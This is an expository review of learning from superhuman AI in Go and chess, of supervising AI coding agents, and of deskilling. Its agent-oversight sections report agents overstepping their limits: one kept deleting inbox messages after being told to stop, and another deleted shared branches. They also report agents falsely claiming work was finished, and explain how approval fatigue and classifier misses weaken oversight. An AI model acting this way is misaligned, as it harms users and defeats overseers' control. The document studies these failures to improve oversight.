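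"Strategic tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, and it rises when many parts of the board affect one another at once. Suppose a board has four parts and every link has strength 1. If the parts form two separate pairs, the tension is 1, and a player can deal with each pair on its own. If every part is linked to every other, the tension is 3, and a move anywhere affects the whole board.

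In professional Go games from 1980 to 2026, tension was higher after 2016 than before. But AlphaGo can't have started the rise, because tension was fairly steady until 2007 and began rising around 2008, about eight years before AlphaGo. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its old level.

Cerioli and colleagues point out that an earlier generation of programs, including Crazy Stone, appeared around 2006. Those programs could not beat top professionals, and timing alone is no better evidence for their influence than for AlphaGo's. The surge after 2016 is consistent with AI having sped up a change already under way, though the paper's title claims more than that.

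Higher tension doesn't mean better play, either. Random moves produce even more of it for most of the game, and beginners produce more than masters because they leave many groups weak. Modern professionals stand out because their positions are both tense and coordinated. They don't handle these positions as well as engines do, since their error rate climbs through the late middle of the game while the engines' stays low. They also haven't simply copied the engines' habits. Compared with players before 2016, they place stones slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with the opponent's stones, whereas the engines in mixed computer tournaments do the opposite.

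The best way to account for other causes is to find similar players who lacked the technology during the same years. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Shin and colleagues of one such group, professional players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the open-source engines. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. If, for example, players with access had gained 2 points and the soldiers 0.5, the effect of access would be about 1.5 points, provided the two groups would otherwise have improved equally.

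That condition is doubtful here. Soldiers presumably had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents, which could have held them back with or without an engine. A small group can also improve without the change being statistically significant. Even so, this comparison is stronger evidence that AI caused the improvement than a graph that bends in 2016, because the soldiers had also heard of AlphaGo.

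### Copying a move and knowing why it works

A professional who memorised KataGo's moves would score well on decision quality without understanding any of them. Shin and colleagues (2023) tested for this by removing the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found a similar rise in quality among the rest. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games have reached a sequence new to the records by move 21. Replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommended line improved as well.

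These tests show that professionals did more than memorise whole openings, but they don't rule out memorising parts. A corner pattern learned from an engine can appear on a board whose overall position is new, and Silver says professionals study such patterns. A player may also have memorised the engine's second choice, which counts as a departure from its first. Strong moves could also come from consulting an engine during the game, and Shin, Kim and Kim's measure was sensitive enough to detect this in a match where a professional had cheated.

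A test should distinguish understanding from copying by changing the feature that makes the move good. In the bishop puzzle, the detour is worthwhile because it provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king. An examiner could alter the position so that the pawn move no longer weakens the king, and see whether the player still makes the detour. Someone who has learned only the manoeuvre will play it in both positions, while someone who knows the reason for it will play it only in the original. The player who knows the reason should also recognise a position that looks quite different but where provoking a pawn move serves the same purpose.

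Schut and colleagues' new puzzles test whether players can use a concept but not whether they can tell when it applies, because it applied to every puzzle in the final phase. A player who doesn't know a rule's limits may use it where it does harm, as in the experiment with disguised noughts and crosses, where people did worse after learning part of a correct rule.

Asking people to explain a move is a useful second check, but it can make their skill look lower or higher than it is. Shapiro's chess experts made good decisions that they couldn't put into words, and a student can repeat a coach's explanation without being able to apply it.

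### A discovery passed from person to person

An expert who has learned something from a machine may forget it or fail to pass it on. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine's strategy could persist in groups of people after the machine was removed.

The 1,155 participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network. Each move scored between −50 and +400 points. People tend to avoid losses, but the best strategy was to accept some at the start to reach the moves worth 400. The players formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, which practised on 1,000 networks in the time people took to practise on six.

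Later generations contained only people. Each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before attempting the same network alone. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. Every network was new, so memorising a route was useless.

In the all-human populations, one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 populations that had included machines, and in nine of them somebody still used it in every later generation. These populations outscored the all-human ones by about 405 points in the generation that learned directly from the machines and by 229 points three generations later. The smaller lead suggests that some of the knowledge was lost, but the estimates are too uncertain to say how much.

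After learning from others, players wrote down how they had approached the game. Other players never saw these notes, so nobody had a reason to write them for an audience. In the populations with machines, about 30% to 50% of people mentioned deliberately accepting losses, compared with almost nobody in the others. Since their networks were also new, this is good evidence that many players had understood the strategy. The rest may have learned to follow it without being able to state it, or may not have learned it at all.

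Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery will last if people are unlikely to make it themselves, can learn it from one another, and can see that it works. The last condition was crucial in their computer simulation, where machines helped hard discoveries spread when simulated people learned from the highest scorer, but not when they learned from someone at random.

The experiment met these conditions by design. The strategy fits into one sentence, and 90% of people in the first generation of learners chose a machine to learn from because the scores made the choice easy. Go comes fairly close, since games end with a winner and engines evaluate each move. Medicine usually doesn't, because a radiologist who adopts a new way of reading a shadow may wait months to learn whether it was right, and some of her patients will never have a definitive test. An interface meant to teach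 her would have to show her each result alongside the decision it concerns.

### More new moves, less variety

If everyone learns from the same few programs, players may become better and more alike. The 2023 study by Shin and colleagues seems at first to show them becoming less alike. The researchers identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had recorded before. That move should come later as the records grow, and for decades it did. After 2016 it came sharply earlier, even when the researchers added 600,000 moves from computer games to the records to discount moves that programs had played first.

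The paper's title suggests that this novelty improved people's decisions, but the figures support that only weakly. Before the new programs, the first new move of a game was 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. New moves then improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which left new moves just 0.09 points behind. But each game has only one such move among as many as 60, so its extra improvement accounts for a tiny part of the overall gain.

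*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that when a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human Go matches, the players' moves increasingly matched the program's, with a steep rise from 2017. Cerioli and colleagues cite other studies, which found that players converged on fewer patterns and that opening strategies changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then stabilised.

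Teaching people what a system has discovered can make their choices both more novel and more alike. Suppose 100 players are divided equally among four traditional openings. Two players chosen at random will share an opening about a quarter of the time. A program then shows them all a fifth opening, and 90 of them adopt it. Those 90 players are now playing something new, but two players chosen at random will share an opening about 81% of the time.

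Players should converge somewhat as they improve. If one move really is best, strong players will choose it more often than weak ones, and nothing of value is lost. The danger is that the program misjudges a type of position and everyone who trains with it learns the same mistake, leaving fewer people to play the alternatives that could expose it. An interface could reduce this risk by showing several moves of nearly equal value without ranking one first, or by letting players train with programs that learned separately. It is less certain how much variety professionals have lost than that they have improved, since agreeing with an engine more often isn't the same as playing fewer kinds of game.

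### Why AlphaFold has not taught biologists the same way

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Scientists use its predictions, but Brinkmann and colleagues observe that these have not so far led to new human intuitions like those in Go and chess. They classify AlphaFold as a discovery that people can neither learn nor preserve.

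That may be right, but the lack of new intuitions isn't enough to show it. Go professionals have a strong reason to learn from engines, because they can't use one during a match. A biologist who wants the shape of a protein can ask AlphaFold every time, so she would gain little from spending years learning to predict shapes herself. She would also have less to practise on, because AlphaFold gives her a finished structure with no sequence of choices to compare with her own, while a Go player can have an engine evaluate each of the hundred or so decisions in a game.

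Schut and colleagues suggest that their method could form a framework for other systems, but they tried it only on AlphaZero. The method contrasts strong and weak lines of play from AlphaZero's search, and AlphaFold doesn't supply an equivalent. For proteins, a researcher would need another source of contrasts, such as pairs of similar sequences that fold differently. The researcher would then have to teach the resulting concepts to biologists and test whether the biologists could apply them to proteins they hadn't seen.

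In Brinkmann and colleagues' game, people still used the machines' strategy after the machines were gone. If AlphaFold disappeared, biologists would keep the structures it had already predicted but would have learned little about how to predict the next one.

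## Supervising systems that act on their own

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure, and a biologist decides what to do with it. An AI agent works toward a given goal by taking a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. A wrong prediction does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent can delete a database before anyone notices that something is wrong.

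People who use agents have to set the goal, decide what the agent may do without asking, notice when it goes wrong and take back control in time. They may be able to do the first two well even if the agent is far better at the task, because they know what they want and what they aren't willing to lose. Noticing when the agent goes wrong is harder, since it can mean judging steps they could not have taken themselves.

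### Who decides and who acts

In 1951, a committee of the US National Research Council compared the strengths of people and machines before the country built a national air traffic control system. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces the resulting list, known as Fitts's list after the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the list, machines are faster, more consistent and better at exact calculation, while people are better at recognising patterns, correcting errors and using judgement.

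Parts of the list are out of date, since the AI in the chest X-ray experiment recognised patterns better than most of the radiologists did. Critics objected that the list encourages engineers to look for places where a machine can replace a person. It leaves out the new work each replacement creates, such as watching the machine.

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated underwater vehicles, described ten levels of automation:

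| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| **1** | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| **2** | Lists all the options |
| **3** | Narrows them down to a few |
| **4** | Suggests one |
| **5** | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| **6** | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| **7** | Acts, then informs the person |
| **8** | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
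| **9** | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| **10** | Decides everything and ignores the person |

A system that marks a tumour for a doctor is at level 4. A coding agent can work at several levels within a minute. For example, it can edit a file without asking, which is level 7, and then ask permission to run a command, which is level 5. Giving the whole product a single level would therefore hide the most important one, the level at which it takes its riskiest actions.

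The scale describes who has authority, but not whether they can use it. At level 5 the person can refuse every action, but if she approves requests without reading them, the computer is in effect acting alone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers should choose an agent's autonomy deliberately instead of treating it as an inevitable result of greater capability.

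### What automation leaves people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating an industrial process can make its operator's job harder. Designers leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails. The unusual conditions at that point require more skill than normal operation, but the operator has had little practice because she has spent her time watching.

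An operator who takes over from an automated system in an emergency needs to know what the process has been doing. Someone who has been controlling it by hand already knows, but someone who has only been monitoring it has to work this out during the emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

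Another of her arguments applies directly to systems that outperform their users. If a computer makes the decisions because people can't make them well or quickly enough, a human supervisor can't check each one as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may have no good basis for doing so.

Air France flight 447 shows how quickly a handover can fail. In June 2009, the plane was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. One of them raised the nose, and the plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

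The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute, but the pilots never recognised the stall. French accident investigators found that the two co-pilots at the controls when the autopilot disconnected had not practised manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The warning system made matters worse by silencing the stall warning when the measured speed became very low, because the software treated the reading as invalid. Lowering the nose, the right response, could bring the reading back into range and set off the warning again.

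Cummings attributes the crash to pilots who lacked the expertise to cope with the uncertainty. She contrasts it with the Hudson River landing earlier that year, after a plane lost both engines. The captain decided where to land while the flight computer continued to keep the plane balanced and at the right gliding speed, so he didn't have to take over everything at once.

These accidents show that a designer has to plan what the person will know, and what the computer will still do, at handover. Autopilots keep a plane stable better than people can, and nothing in these accidents shows that pilots would be safer without them.

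### The controls of a coding agent

Coding agents are among the most closely studied agents in everyday use. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. These percentages are approximate because an AI model classified the decisions. For each instruction, the agent took about ten actions and produced about 2,400 words of output.

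Many agents can present a plan before they start. Users can contribute to the plan because it is in ordinary language and concerns decisions they still mostly make themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action.

A plan is less useful if the agent doesn't follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 51% gave changes beyond the request as a reason for stepping in. An interface could compare each action with the approved plan and pause the agent when the two differ.

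Permission requests usually show the command an agent is about to run, and the user has to work out what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, part of the problem was an approval request that did not make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

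A better request would show which files the command would change or delete and whether the user could recover them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends making reversibility clearer. It also recommends separate ways to refuse one action and to refuse a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent denied permission to delete a folder with one command might try another command.

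While the agent works, it summarises its progress so that the user doesn't have to read thousands of words of output. But the summary comes from the system she is checking, and it can leave out or misstate what went wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. A program can check some of these claims, for instance by comparing "all tests pass" with the test log.

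That record is part of the log, which lists the agent's actions in order. The log is more reliable than a summary if separate software writes it and the agent can't change it. But it is long, and it records commands without the reasons for them. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions. Logs therefore mostly help people reconstruct damage afterward.

An interrupt button works only if the user notices the problem in time and the agent stops. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop. A typed instruction is only more text for the model to process, so a dependable stop control has to cut off the agent's access to the mailbox whether or not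 the model follows instructions.

Programmers can easily undo changes to code because they use version control, which keeps earlier copies of their files, but it can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. Agents also act outside the folder they are working in. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared copy of a project. An interface should therefore ask for approval mainly before actions it can't reverse, and save a copy before other actions.

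### How closely people look

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but that rate doesn't by itself show that they have stopped reading them. If only three requests in 100 deserved refusal, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. Measuring how many bad requests users catch requires knowing which requests are bad.

Anthropic had a research firm test whether people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

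Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to make automated approval the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Those who reached 50 approvals may already have been the fastest clickers, which would exaggerate the decline within a session. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so careful owners of real projects could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

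Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily give an agent's actions the same scrutiny. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who closely checked most or all of the code said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look, as did 67% of the others. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Knowing the risks probably doesn't cause carelessness. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more requests, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

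Code review may also become less thorough with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public projects during 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and their comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last. Approval of human-written code in those projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

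The agents' code may have improved, though, and the researchers didn't measure its quality directly. A reviewer who approves a change also has less to comment on, so fewer comments don't prove that she read less.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from beginners. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. A third-party summary of the same Anthropic study on jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40% for the most experienced users. It also says their rate of interrupting the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. They may be replacing approval of every step with watching and stepping in. This makes sense when they can reverse the agent's actions, but stepping in comes too late when an action does its damage at once.

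Rules set in advance could reduce the number of requests. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. In another group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the users, who blocked 53.9% of the seven.

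A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked 97 of 245 excessive actions, or 39.6%. Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Some participants may also have welcomed an unrequested action, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But the experiment does not support the idea that letting people write their own rules is enough to protect them.

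### One supervisor and twenty agents

Suppose one person supervises 20 agents and each asks for approval six times an hour. That makes 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds. If a proper review takes two minutes, she can complete 30 an hour, which is enough for five agents. In general,

largest number of agents = 60 / (requests per agent per hour × minutes per review)

The real limit is lower, because five agents would fill every minute of her hour, leaving her no time to notice a problem that no agent had asked about. Requests that arrived together would also have to wait. With 20 agents, she would have to leave three-quarters of the requests waiting, approve them unread, or spend only a quarter of the necessary time on each request. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists this kind of saturated oversight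 among the ways multi-agent systems fail.

Better agents aren't necessarily easier to supervise. An agent that works twice as fast may send its supervisor twice as many requests an hour, which would halve the number of agents one person can supervise. Supervising even a few agents is also tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

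### Agents that wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now build agents damages the abilities users need to oversee them. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct, safe and consistent with the plan. The agent produces more material than she can read, so she falls back on shortcuts. Over time she loses practice at the task and knows less about what is going on, so she gets worse at catching errors just as the agent takes on more work.

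Mitchell and colleagues add that tired users' approvals could affect the agents themselves, because developers may use approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on their approvals would produce agents whose work is easy to approve, whether or not it is right. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has occurred, but it is plausible given the finding that training on human ratings can make wrong answers more convincing.

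Their remedies also include changes to the review process and working conditions. An interface could ask the user to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so that she can review them together. An employer could require breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and drop productivity targets that reward quick approval. The employer could also plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people are judged by it.

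Some of these remedies take time that a busy supervisor doesn't have. If recording her own view adds 30 seconds to a two-minute review, she can supervise only four agents instead of five. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, measures of this kind reduced overreliance but didn't improve overall accuracy. Grouping requests saves time. If she can review an agent's six requests from the past hour together in five minutes, she can supervise 12 agents, provided that nothing irreversible happens before the review.

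Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise while its plan is still unfolding. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The experienced users who interrupted more often may have been adapting.

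### Reviewing less, but choosing what to review

A common reply to overload is that people shouldn't review everything. They could check a random sample, concentrate on the riskiest requests or leave routine approvals to software. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since their list includes automatic checks and limits that save people's attention for decisions that need it.

Anthropic's "auto mode" takes automation furthest. A second AI model checks actions that could do harm and blocks dangerous ones the user hasn't authorised. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

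In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers had refused only six of the 116 it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic also found unrequested serious harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker because the users and tasks may have differed between the two groups.

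An early version of the classifier did less well on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to clean up proposed changes doesn't authorise overwriting a project's history. The user can settle such a case because she knows what she meant. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

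Combining the methods would let the supervisor catch more dangerous requests in less time. In an eight-hour day, the 20 agents send 960 requests, and she can properly review 240 of them. If one request in 100 is dangerous, or about ten a day, and she recognises every dangerous request she reviews, she would catch two or three by reviewing a random sample. A classifier that missed 17% of dangerous requests and wrongly flagged 0.4% of safe ones, as Anthropic's early version did, would flag eight dangerous requests and about four safe ones. Reviewing those 12 would take her 24 minutes.

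She could spend the rest of the day reviewing a sample of the requests the classifier had allowed. She would find a miss only every two or three days, but over several months she could estimate how often the classifier fails and on what kinds of action. A second AI model can't fully replace her review, since AI critics may miss the same errors as the systems they check.

Automating the routine approvals brings back Bainbridge's problem. The supervisor gets the cases the classifier couldn't settle but misses the ordinary ones, from which she might have learned what normal work looks like. The random sample would give her some of that experience, which is another reason not to let the classifier select everything she sees.

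### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control critical infrastructure, as well as AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it acts on its own.

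The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Where appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people responsible to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

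When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

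These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind describe what overseers must be able to do but hardly address whether they can do it at every decision. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could clearly see the dangerous command and had a working button to refuse it, but 86% approved it. A stop button and a warning about automation bias are therefore weak evidence that people can oversee a system effectively. A provider could offer better evidence by planting errors during realistic work and reporting how many the overseers caught.

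## Keeping the user's own skill

A supervisor who catches most planted errors this year may catch fewer after several years of leaving the work to the system. Researchers call this loss of unaided ability deskilling, and Bainbridge warned of it in factory operators. People who are still learning the work may never acquire the ability.

A system can improve a user's performance while weakening their ability to work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes performance, how well someone does while practising, from learning, what they can still do later and under different conditions. Recalling a method, noticing a mistake and correcting it all make practice harder, but this effort often makes learning last longer. A system that takes over these steps improves the user's current work but removes some of the practice that would have improved their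 later work.

In the example of the 100 questions, the user scored 60 alone and 83 with the system. Suppose that a year later the system has been updated, and she scores 88 with it but only 50 alone. An employer who records only the joint score would see an improvement. But the user now knows less when she decides which of the system's answers to reject, and she will do worse than before when the system is down.

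Using a strong system doesn't always weaken people, as the Go professionals showed, but they still played their matches without one.

### One model, two tutors

Most comparisons of interfaces also change the AI model, which makes it hard to test whether the interface itself affects learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by testing two mathematics tutors built on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4. Nearly a thousand students took part, in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

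In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam with similar problems. Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had just their books and notes. Others had a chat window like ChatGPT's, with an instruction for GPT-4 to help the student solve the problem. A third group had the same chat window with much longer instructions, which included the correct solution and common mistakes. In this version, GPT-4 had to ask for the student's own work before helping, and could give hints but never the full solution.

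An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores, shown here out of 100 and adjusted for differences such as previous grades:

| | No AI | Plain chat | Tutor with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Practice, with help** | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| **Exam, without help** | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Students with the plain chat did 48% better than the no-AI group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Those with the tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. The margin of error on that last result runs from roughly 9% worse to 7% better, so the tutor may still have done some harm. There is also no sign that students with the tutor learned more than the no-AI group, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high.

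Students using the plain chat most often just asked for the answer. GPT-4 gave the right one only 51% of the time, so its mistakes could have misled them. Bastani and colleagues think copying caused the harm, because they found no significant sign that GPT-4's errors of logic on a practice problem lowered scores on the matching exam problem. But on problems GPT-4 always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points instead of 5.4, and a loss that small could be due to chance, so wrong answers may have caused part of the harm. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but this also makes copying more rewarding.

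The exam came at the end of the same session, so the experiment can't show how much students remembered weeks later. The tutor also combined several changes, and any of them could have protected learning.

### What learners ask for

Professional programmers can lose out in the same way when they learn something new. Fan describes an experiment from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code. Engineers with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so if scores followed a bell curve, about 77% of the engineers without AI would have beaten the average engineer with it.

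Shen and Tamkin also studied screen recordings to see how the engineers had used the AI. Those who delegated the work to it learned less, while those who used it but stayed engaged with the task preserved their learning. However, the engineers chose how to work, so the more able or motivated ones may have been more likely to stay engaged.

Other experiments found similar losses. In trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate results but lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

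In a supervised experiment with 211 people, however, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

*GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (2025) reports a trial in four high-school classes where some students learning English had GPT-4 sessions instead of ordinary homework. The students who used GPT-4 learned no less than the others, and one group learned more. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%. People with no help improved by 1.85%, but they are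 easier to outperform than students who have a textbook.

In several of these experiments, people who used AI to understand the material did better than people who used it to produce the answer. But as Fan points out, none of them randomly assigned whether participants did the thinking themselves. Researchers can assign an interface, but a student given hints may click through them without thinking, and a student given a full solution may check every line.

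How AI affects skills across whole populations is also unknown. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, mostly with people who already have the relevant skills, but these records don't show what users can do alone. "Faster Completion, Less Learning", a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, has both kinds of data. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. They did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered and better on unsupervised ones, which suggests that some used AI to answer the unsupervised tests. FutureEd notes that the study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

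### Doctors who already had the skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

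In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations with the AI switched off, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took in more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. The doctors may have been seeing different patients or working faster, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Even with the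 AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which is below the earlier unaided rate, though not significantly. Randomised trials, by contrast, have found that AI raises detection by about eight points on average.

Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the fall, because the doctors did only 18% fewer unaided examinations in the second period than in the first. If the AI caused the fall, it probably made them look less carefully when they worked without it. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that reliance on the AI could make doctors less motivated, focused and responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

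*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they kept none of the gain afterwards.

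The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a lapse in attention could have disappeared by the time Pedersen and colleagues looked for it. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from the AI and had little reason to rely on it. The trial's margin of error doesn't rule out a lasting fall of about five points for them.

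Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

### Counting the abilities left behind

Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, proposes judging a way of working with AI by both its immediate results and the abilities it leaves people with. Under this framework, which Heydari calls adaptive complementarity, a new arrangement is worth adopting if

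(gain now) + γ × (gain in future value) > cost of switching

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Suppose a firm's trainee programmers use an assistant that writes code for them, and the firm considers replacing it with one that gives hints first. The trainees would lose 30 hours of output this year but gain skills worth 50 hours next year. If γ is 0.9, the left side is −30 + 45 = 15, so the firm should switch if switching takes less than 15 hours. If the firm expects many trainees to leave and sets γ at 0.5, the left side is −5, so the firm should keep the old assistant. The trainees might choose differently, because they take their skills with them when they leave.

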